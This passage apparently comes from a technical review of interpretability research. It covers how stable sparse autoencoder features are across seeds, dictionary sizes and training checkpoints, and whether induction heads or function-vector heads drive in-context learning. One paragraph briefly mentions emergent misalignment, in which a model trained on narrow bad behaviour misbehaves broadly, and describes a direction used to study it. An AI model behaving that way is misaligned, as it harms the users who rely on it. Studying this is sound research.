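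Within a single model, comparing features by direction and comparing them by activation seem to give similar results. Lim and colleagues matched features by direction across dictionaries for Pythia-70M, then checked when the features were active. The median correlation between matched features was 0.90, while each feature's second-best match had a median correlation of at most 0.03. Features with matching directions were therefore usually active on the same text. Between two models, researchers can use only the activation comparison, unless they first convert one model's activations into the other's space.

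### Early evidence for shared features

The first large comparison in language models used neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. This percentage is a poor estimate of how many features the models share, because two models can represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons.

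Lan and colleagues (2024) instead compared whole sets of autoencoder features. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, they found similar feature spaces in different models, especially in the middle layers. This is general evidence for universality, but it doesn't establish whether a small model has a particular feature that a larger model uses.

Templeton and colleagues (2024) studied which concepts get a feature in dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports that these dictionaries acquired features roughly in order of how often the concepts occur in the data. A concept therefore has to be more common to get a feature in a small dictionary than in a large one.

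Michaud and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Suppose that each feature is either present or absent, and that representing it takes one entry in the dictionary. An autoencoder with N entries then reduces its error most by learning the N most common features. If the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency

p_i ∝ 1 / i^(1 + α)

then doubling the dictionary extends it to features that are 2^(1 + α) times rarer. With α = 0.5, the value in one of their simulations, that is about 2.8 times rarer.

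### Two dictionaries for the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that about 30% of the features were shared. The other 70% can't reflect differences between language models, since the model was the same. As with attention heads, a comparison across model sizes needs this variation between seeds as its baseline.

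Gerasimov and colleagues measured this variation feature by feature, with 96 TopK autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one dictionary reappeared in about 75% of the others. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The design of the autoencoder made a large difference:

| Autoencoder | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
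|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The penalty produced the most repeatable dictionary, but that dictionary reconstructed the activations least accurately. Repeatability alone is not a good reason to prefer one dictionary to another, because it would be easy to make a very repeatable dictionary that left out most of what the model represents.

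The features a dictionary learns also depend on how much it is trained. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its features with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. Yet even the 5-million-token dictionary reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well before its features have stabilized. More training doesn't remove all the variation. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

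Lim and colleagues found that allowing more features to be active can greatly reduce the share that recur across dictionaries. In Pythia-70M, about 64% of features recurred in all three dictionaries with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but only about 3% with k = 256. Most features were hardly ever active at k = 256, but even among the rest, only 16% recurred.

### Do the unstable features matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though they removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable features being active less than half as often. The unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles.

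The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so they were not simply noise. Similarly, two people can describe every location on a flat map using different directions, one by distances north and east and the other by distances northeast and northwest.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could happen using artificial activations made from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the first 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. This shows that the explanation can work, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2. The shared region is also large, since its effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space's, so finding it again is a much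 weaker result than finding a particular feature again.

Comparing a model's dictionary with one from an untrained model is a useful control. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, but automatic descriptions of those features could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore not enough to show that the model learned the feature.

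### A few huge activations

The most important features can be the least repeatable. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) removed features one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal harmed the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no match in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features picked at random.

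They trace the problem to massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These can make almost all of the variation in a layer lie along one direction (97% in GPT-2). A TopK autoencoder can reconstruct that direction with one feature, or with several that point partly along it and partly sideways, as long as the sideways parts cancel. Different seeds produce different combinations. Removing one feature from a combination leaves the others' sideways parts uncancelled, which does a lot of damage and makes the feature look important.

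Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred across seeds rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, but the share for the whole dictionary stayed at 44–68%. The correction therefore fixes the ranking of important features but not seed dependence in general.

This conflicts less with Gerasimov and colleagues' result than it seems to, because they removed random samples of stable and unstable features, and the features that combine to rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and repeatability across all features. The importance ranking is badly distorted only at the top, where researchers usually look to find which features a task needs.

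The same direction distorts the usual measure of quality. If it accounts for a share w of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

error outside that direction ≈ reported error / (1 − w)

In Qwen2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The first figure alone would make the dictionary look nearly complete.

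### Features that persist in larger dictionaries

Researchers have also worried that features depend on the size of the dictionary. A broad feature in a small dictionary may split into several narrower ones in a larger one, which suggests there is no definite list of features to compare. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that such a list does exist, and that larger dictionaries recover more of it, starting with the most common features.

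One study compared dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. The same comparison with principal components, a standard way of summarizing data, mostly gave 0% and never more than 15%.

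If the theory is right, a broad feature lost through splitting should also come back once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and its narrower versions. This prediction is risky because the usual account of splitting gives no reason to expect it. Peng and colleagues found cases where it held. But embedding models do a different job from text-generating models, so the 70% figure may not apply to Pythia or GPT-2.

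### Missing from the model or from the dictionary?

Peng and colleagues' result shows that failing to find a feature can be misleading. The same model can appear to have a feature when studied with a small dictionary, lack it with a medium one and have it again with a large one.

Researchers often make a dictionary's size a fixed multiple of the width of the model's activations, which adds a bias against smaller models. Lim and colleagues used a multiple of 16, which gave Pythia-70M 8,192 features and Pythia-410M 16,384. Under Michaud and colleagues' simple model with α = 0.5, the larger dictionary would reach features about 2.8 times rarer. A comparison could then find rare features only in Pythia-410M even if both models had them.

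Even a very large dictionary may miss some features. Some features may form a continuous shape instead of a single direction, as the days of the week might form a circle. An autoencoder can keep reducing its error by adding entries for such a shape instead of for rarer features. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a dictionary with 100 million entries captured only 3 million features. They don't know whether real dictionaries have this problem, because nobody knows the true frequencies and shapes of a language model's features.

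A researcher who is interested in one particular feature can avoid the dictionary altogether. One option is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the information directly from the activations. Another is to subtract the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) does this for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly more broadly. For each model and layer, the direction is

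v = average over 50 prompts of (activation on the misaligned answer − activation on the aligned answer)

According to the paper, v may also reflect differences in content or style. A probe has a similar limitation, since it can find information that the model never uses. But if a well-trained probe fails on the small model and succeeds on the large one, that is better evidence that the small model lacks the feature than a gap in its dictionary would be.

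### Counting features by model size

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) make the most direct claim about size in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They trained an autoencoder on Pythia-12B's activations for about 26,000 exam questions and kept the features with reliable labels, such as "Newton's Laws Applications". They then counted how many of these features each of the other nine Pythia sizes activated. Models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated under 5% of them. The 410-million-parameter model activated about 95%, and larger models stayed near or above that level.

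Sawmya and colleagues suggest that models need a certain capacity to store these concepts, but their method gives reasons to doubt that the sudden jump is real. They used a single dictionary, made for the largest model, and rotated each smaller model's activations to fit that model's space as closely as possible. This shows how many of the 12-billion-parameter model's features appear in the expected direction after rotation, so it could miss concepts that a smaller model has but arranges differently. They report that the rotation preserved the geometry of each model's activations, but any rotation does that, whether or not the features line up.

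The autoencoder also allowed only one active feature per question. For a small model to activate so few of the labelled features, nearly all the questions must have activated either the same few features or features without reliable labels. That could happen if the model didn't distinguish physics from law, or if one large component common to all the questions dominated the rotated activations, as massive activations do in other Pythia models.

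Training a separate dictionary for each model size and matching features by when they are active would be a fairer test, as would training probes for each subject. Until someone runs such a test, the jump at 410 million parameters is weak evidence that the smaller models lack these concepts.

### Following features through training

Separate dictionaries for two checkpoints have the same seed problem as separate dictionaries for two models. A crosscoder avoids it by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Each checkpoint θ has its own encoder and decoder, but they share a single list of feature strengths z:

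z = σ(Σ_θ W_enc^θ h^θ + b_enc)

ĥ^θ = W_dec^θ z + b_dec^θ

Each feature therefore has one label throughout training but a separate direction at every checkpoint. The length of that direction, called the decoder norm, indicates how strongly the feature is present. If a feature doesn't help rebuild a checkpoint's activations, the training penalty pushes its decoder norm at that checkpoint towards zero. The same design can cover different models, but most evidence about weaker models comes from checkpoints.

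*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), by Ge, Shu and colleagues, applies crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Feature directions changed sharply at that point, and the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. A dictionary trained only on the finished model would therefore miss many early features. Sawmya and colleagues used such a dictionary to estimate when concepts formed in Pythia-12B, so their estimates are doubtful.

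Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, nearly as long as they could have. Eleven of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 and never faded would be present in 21 of them, or 66%.

More complex features tended to reach their peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads usually form much earlier, by about step 2,400, so we can't infer when the heads that carry out a computation formed from when a related feature appears in one layer.

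### Do features grow when performance does?

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed features for subject-verb agreement. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50% after 128 million training tokens to over 90% after 4 billion, and then stayed level until the end at 286 billion. They trained crosscoders on groups of checkpoints and estimated each feature's effect on the task at each one. They then expressed each effect as a share of the total:

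share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| over all the checkpoints compared

A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. It had almost no effect at first, mattered most at 4 billion tokens and remained useful. A feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", had shares of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82, so most of its effect came after accuracy had stopped rising. Early in training, many of the important features instead responded to particular word fragments.

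Features and performance therefore changed together early in training, but the features kept changing after accuracy levelled off. The same happened in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. It performed about equally well on agreement after 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, but by the later checkpoint more of its important features served several languages, especially languages written in Latin script. A researcher couldn't have inferred this change from the scores, and would have been wrong to expect a higher score because of it.

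A feature can also form before it improves the output, because the model still has to learn to use it. *Learning to Read Out* examines the readout, the matrix that converts the final vector into logits. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B preferred "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers kept the same final vector but used the readout from the end of training, the preference changed to "are". Probes could also tell from the activations whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's answers reflected it.

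To test whether the readout caused such delays, the researchers trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the outputs caught up with the encoded information sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. When an ability appears early in training can therefore depend on the readout as well as on the features.

Ge and colleagues report causal links between the growth of features and performance on tasks, including subject-verb agreement. They measure these links with attribution scores for each feature at a given checkpoint. This method can connect a feature to performance the model has already reached, but it doesn't predict when an ability will appear.

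### Does removing the features remove the ability?

Bayazit and colleagues disabled the ten most important features for each agreement task, one at a time, and measured how this changed the preference for the correct verb at two checkpoints. Their attribution scores largely predicted which features mattered more at one checkpoint than at the other, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 in both Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. Decoder norms were less predictive, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.84 respectively. A feature can therefore be strongly present in a checkpoint without contributing much to the task.

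This confirms that the scores identify features with real effects, but it doesn't show that the ability depends on them. The model might compensate for the loss of any one feature, or use others that the dictionary lacks. In the three-checkpoint crosscoder for Pythia-1B, replacing the finished model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised its loss on ordinary text by 0.54, compared with 0.03 for the earliest checkpoint. So the dictionary left out more of what the finished model uses than of what the earliest checkpoint uses.

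To show that the features are necessary, researchers would have to remove them all at once, with the same controls as for circuits. Li and Subramani came closer to this by removing many IOI features together from Gemma 2 2B, and found that only each sentence's own features mattered. A comparison of weaker models should therefore look for the features that each example uses, as well as those most common across a task.

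## Do induction heads explain in-context learning at every size?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its input without changing its weights. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, account for most of this ability in transformers of every size. The evidence was strong for very small models, and many researchers accepted the explanation for large ones too. Later experiments found that much of what people now call in-context learning depends little on these heads in larger models. This is the best-documented case of a mechanistic explanation weakening as models grew.

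### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use the term for two different things. One is few-shot accuracy, which measures how well a model does a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". The other is the tendency of a model to predict late tokens in a text better than early ones, because it has more text to draw on. The usual measure, now called the token-loss difference, is

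token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

averaged over many texts. Loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, in units called nats. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.

Olsson and colleagues used the token-loss difference because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They recognized that it can't isolate any particular behaviour but expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average.

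### The case for induction heads

The first evidence was about timing. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never improved much.

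The models' errors also changed as the explanation implies. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Other mechanisms could have formed at the same time, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction easier. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key before it:

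new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested a modified architecture in which each head learns a weight, between 0 and 1, for mixing the previous token's key with the current token's. A head can then match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models also showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. The paper also tested small models with individual heads removed. In those without MLPs, almost all of the difference in loss between early and late tokens came from induction heads.

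"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations of these heads in its large models and relies partly on examples instead. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the usual test on repeated random tokens but also attended to the matching words when the model read translations of a sentence. Another head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category in a made-up classification task. These heads can evidently do more than literal copying, but the examples don't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on them.

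Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence accordingly.

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues partly from continuity. Its measurements look much the same at every model size, so the simplest assumption is that the mechanism is the same too. The paper warns that larger models have room for more kinds of cooperation between heads, and that these might together contribute more to in-context learning than induction does.

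### Function-vector heads

A rival explanation came from work on function vectors, which two research groups discovered independently. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, taken from the outputs of certain attention heads, called function-vector heads. Adding the vector for "give the opposite" to a model's activations can make it produce opposites even when the prompt contains no examples.

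An induction head copies a particular token, while a function-vector head carries information about which task to perform. That information could help the model produce an answer that isn't in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds. They gave each head a function-vector score in three steps:

1. They ran the model on correct examples of a task and calculated the head's average output.
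2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small" and "big" with "cold". The prompt then no longer showed what the task was.
3. They replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompt with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

If f is the probability of the right answer, then

function-vector score = f(shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − f(shuffled prompt)

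averaged over prompts and tasks. If the replacement raises the probability of "slow" as the opposite of "fast" from 5% to 15%, for example, the head scores 0.10 on that prompt. The score is causal, unlike the usual induction score, which measures only attention.

### What happens when each kind is removed?

Yin and Steinhardt studied seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. But function-vector heads tended to have higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, and induction heads tended to have similarly high function-vector scores.

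This correlation can distort an ablation experiment. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, so a function-vector head with a higher induction score than 92% of the others ranks about 80th for induction. A researcher who removes the top 2% of induction heads, about 20, leaves this head in place, but one who removes the top 10%, about 100, also removes this head and may blame the damage on the loss of induction.

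Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. When they ablated induction heads, they left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, and vice versa.

| Measure | Smallest models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | At 70 million parameters, the two kinds matter about equally | Above 1 billion, removing induction heads does about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads does much more |
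| Token-loss difference | Below 160 million, neither kind matters much more than random heads | Above 345 million, induction heads matter more, but their advantage shrinks with size |

Before Yin and Steinhardt corrected for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy clearly more than removing random heads did. They conclude that most of that reduction came from heads that score high on both measures, and that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads.

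The trend with size is harder to explain. The ablations suggest that function-vector heads become more important as models grow, but function-vector scores show no clear trend. Pythia's 1- and 1.4-billion-parameter models have the highest scores, while those of Pythia-70M and Llama 2 are very low. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that Pythia-70M may be too small to form function-vector heads. If so, the two kinds of head would matter about equally in that model because it has hardly any function-vector heads, rather than because its induction heads are especially useful.

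Removing a whole group of heads can also have little effect because larger effects cancel out. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters and selected heads that respond to the answers in the examples. Some supported the right answer, and others suppressed it. On one task in the 410-million-parameter model, removing the supporting heads lowered the right answer's lead by 0.25 nats, removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both groups barely changed it. Removing only the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across two tasks and all three models.

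Wang didn't study induction heads, but their effects could cancel out in the same way. The result above 1 billion parameters therefore shows that induction heads make little net difference to few-shot accuracy, but individual heads could still affect it. Other heads may also compensate for the missing ones.

### Heads that change from one kind to the other

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads at eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction.

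Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did. Function-vector heads can't explain this early improvement unless they were already useful at scores too low to stand out. They fit the later improvement better, because accuracy kept rising gradually with their scores.

Yin and Steinhardt propose that a model first learns simple copying, and that some of the induction heads involved later develop into more useful function-vector heads. This doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads that seem to change may keep doing induction while taking on other functions, which lowers their induction scores. That would suggest that function-vector heads that don't do induction matter less, but removing those heads did substantial damage.

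### Evidence that induction heads still matter

A year earlier, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in larger models. They removed the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

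The tasks included deciding whether a string of letters follows a pattern. In the repetition task, a string such as "A B A B" is labeled "Foo", and a random string "Bar". The table shows accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model and task | Intact | Induction heads removed | Induction attention blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
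| Llama-3-8B, recursion | 91.5% | 67.9% | 68.7% | 86.5% |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 86.9% |
| InternLM2-20B, recursion | 88.5% | 70.3% | 69.9% | 87.1% |

To block attention, Crosbie and Shutova left the induction heads running but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. This did almost as much damage as removing the heads, or slightly more, which suggests that the heads help by matching patterns. Induction heads also mattered on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B judged whether a sentence was subjective, removing them cut the benefit of examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

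Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova didn't measure function-vector scores, so this explanation could be right. Their attention-blocking experiments don't rule it out either, because the blocked tokens in the letter tasks included the labels "Foo" and "Bar", which a head that works out the task from the examples would also need to read. Wang found that the supporting heads in Pythia give 34 to 52% of their attention to the labels.

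But overlap may not be the whole explanation. Crosbie and Shutova removed only about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads, or about 1%, and in most of Yin and Steinhardt's models, the top 2% of each kind had no heads in common. The tasks also differ. In the letter tasks, the right answer is always one of two words that occur repeatedly in the prompt, so a head can solve them by finding a similar string and copying its label. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's test tasks come from, or are variations on, a collection that also includes many tasks whose answers the model must supply itself, such as naming a country's capital. So both studies may be right about the tasks they used.

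### Copying concepts instead of tokens

The original proposal also allowed for a looser kind of induction that matches and copies similar items rather than identical tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that do something like this in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They call these concept induction heads because the heads copy whole words or names.

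To find them, Feucht and colleagues used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which might be split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from just before the word's second occurrence in one prompt and patched it in just before the same word in a prompt where it hadn't occurred earlier. If this made the model more likely to predict "ax" after "w", the head had presumably carried the whole word and not just the next token.

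Feucht and colleagues found that few heads scored high for both concepts and single tokens. In Llama 2 7B, removing concept heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms but not copying nonsense, while removing token heads did the reverse. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because it can copy them by token or by meaning. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. The effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

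Concept heads are related to function-vector heads, and in each of the two Llama models the same head ranked first in both groups. But the two groups affected translation differently. When Feucht and colleagues patched concept heads from one translation prompt into a second, the model translated the first prompt's word but kept the second prompt's output language. When they patched function-vector heads instead, the model translated the second prompt's word into the first prompt's output language. This suggests that concept heads carry the content to translate and function-vector heads carry the task to perform on it.

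*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high. It describes heads that write "add one" into the residual stream, much as an induction head writes a token, and reports similar mechanisms in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

If all of these count as induction, the 2022 hypothesis looks much more plausible but is also harder to test. The usual test on repeated random tokens will miss many concept heads and doesn't show which abstract items a head can match. The new evidence supports the general idea that models copy and adapt earlier material, but it doesn't show that heads fitting the original definition account for most in-context learning.

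### Training models to copy more

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training that strengthens them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They added snippets to the training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, a snippet preceded about half of the ordinary texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other models trained on snippets with the second half reversed, or on a mixture of both kinds. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation for training.

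Sabry and Belz report that the snippets reliably increased induction activity, but their measurements support this best at the two smaller sizes, where induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the earliest and strongest peaks in its early layers.

Training with snippets did not reliably improve few-shot accuracy at any size. On 14 standard benchmarks, the average scores of the natural-text model and the best model trained with snippets differed by only a few tenths of a point. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, the natural-text model was clearly best at 1 billion parameters.

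Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. The table shows the percentage change in the average score on the 19 tasks.

| Model size | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Forward copies, induction heads removed | Forward copies, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
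| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads hurt the natural-text models most at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets created redundant copying heads, while natural text led the model to depend on a few heads.

The comparison is less clear after accounting for the random ablations. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on natural text, removing induction heads lowered the score by 10.4 points more than removing random heads did. The difference was 14.1 points in the model of the same size trained on forward copies. At the smallest size, removing random heads raised the score by 17%, which also suggests that the scores are noisy.

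The ablation may not have removed the same number of real induction heads from each model. These models have only 12 to 24 heads per layer, so 2% of a layer is less than one head. For their other measurements, Sabry and Belz took the top head in every layer, which gives 30 heads in each 1-billion-parameter model. Twelve of those heads had a positive copying score in the model trained on natural text, but only six did in the model trained on forward copies.

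The snippets also replaced natural text and made the models slightly worse at predicting it, which may have lowered their few-shot scores. The result still counts somewhat against the idea that stronger induction heads are enough to improve few-shot learning. But Sabry and Belz didn't separate induction heads from function-vector heads, so the damage from their ablations doesn't contradict Yin and Steinhardt.

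### Training models to copy less

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, made the opposite change. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with Pythia's configuration but ignored its errors on any token predictable by induction, 31.7% of the total. Training therefore rewarded copying much less. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever exceeded 80% on the induction measure, compared with 12 in an ordinary model. At step 5,000, it could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A control model, trained with errors ignored on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, scored 93.5%.

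Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that require an answer beyond what the examples contain. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may still appear among the examples by chance. They therefore also ran a version that excluded such examples.

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary model | Model with copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
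| Right answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The model with little copying did about as well as the ordinary model on standard prompts, and better when copying couldn't help. It acquired in-context learning at about the same point in training, and it still developed function-vector heads that mattered for these tasks. This is evidence against a strong version of the stepping-stone idea, in which function-vector heads can't form until after a sudden rise in induction. A weaker version remains possible, because the training left some induction behaviour in place.

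Both models have low accuracy, and the main comparison uses only one training run of each, though two further seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter comparison showed similar trends. The ordinary model scores lower without the right answers, which suggests that it might still use copying for some of these tasks.

### Was the first explanation false?

Induction heads do not explain few-shot learning in general. Above about 1 billion parameters, models can do many few-shot tasks without most of their token induction heads, and a model that has few of these heads to begin with can still learn such tasks. The evidence better supports the claim Olsson and colleagues made, which was about the token-loss difference. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations on new models with up to 3 billion parameters.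 It again found that function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy and induction heads more for the token-loss difference.

The token-loss difference favors induction heads partly because it leaves out any effect that is equal at both token positions. Suppose that removing one group of heads raises the loss by 0.20 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token. The difference doesn't change, although the model is worse at both positions. If removing another group raises the loss by 0.05 nats at the 50th token and 0.15 at the 500th, the difference falls by 0.10, even though this group matters less at both positions.

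Kapl and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they removed 9% of the heads from an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. The damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. Yet function-vector heads still mattered more, even late in the text. The token-loss difference can therefore point to induction heads even when the model's predictions depend more on other heads.

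The token-loss difference also mostly measures copying. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only for tokens that induction couldn't predict, the ordinary model no longer showed the sudden improvement early in training. When nearly a third of the tokens are repeated text, a mechanism for repeating text will dominate the average. The evidence supports the claim that induction heads contribute substantially to the token-loss difference in models with billions of parameters, but nobody has shown that they account for most of it.

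It is less certain how much of the change is due to size. The strongest evidence for induction heads came from models with no MLPs, so moving to larger models also changed the architecture. Kapl and colleagues show that design matters even when the number of layers a model runs stays the same. They trained one model by starting with four layers and repeatedly copying them, and another that runs a block of layers twice. When they removed larger shares of induction heads, both models lost more few-shot accuracy than an ordinary model trained on the same text. In the model grown from four layers, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two of the original heads.

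These results also weaken the argument from continuity. Olsson and colleagues asked why none of their measurements showed a difference if large models worked differently. But they mainly measured the formation of induction heads and a loss score that mostly tracks copying. Both could look the same at every size even if larger models learned to do other tasks through other mechanisms.

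## Can an explanation predict how much a weaker model loses?

Researchers have used explanations of in-context learning to predict which heads matter, but not how many points of accuracy a model will lose without them, or on which prompts. Arithmetic allows a stricter test because researchers can generate every problem in a range, each answer is either right or wrong, and the size of an error is a clue to which part failed. There are also two rival explanations of how language models add, which imply different errors.

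### Two accounts of addition

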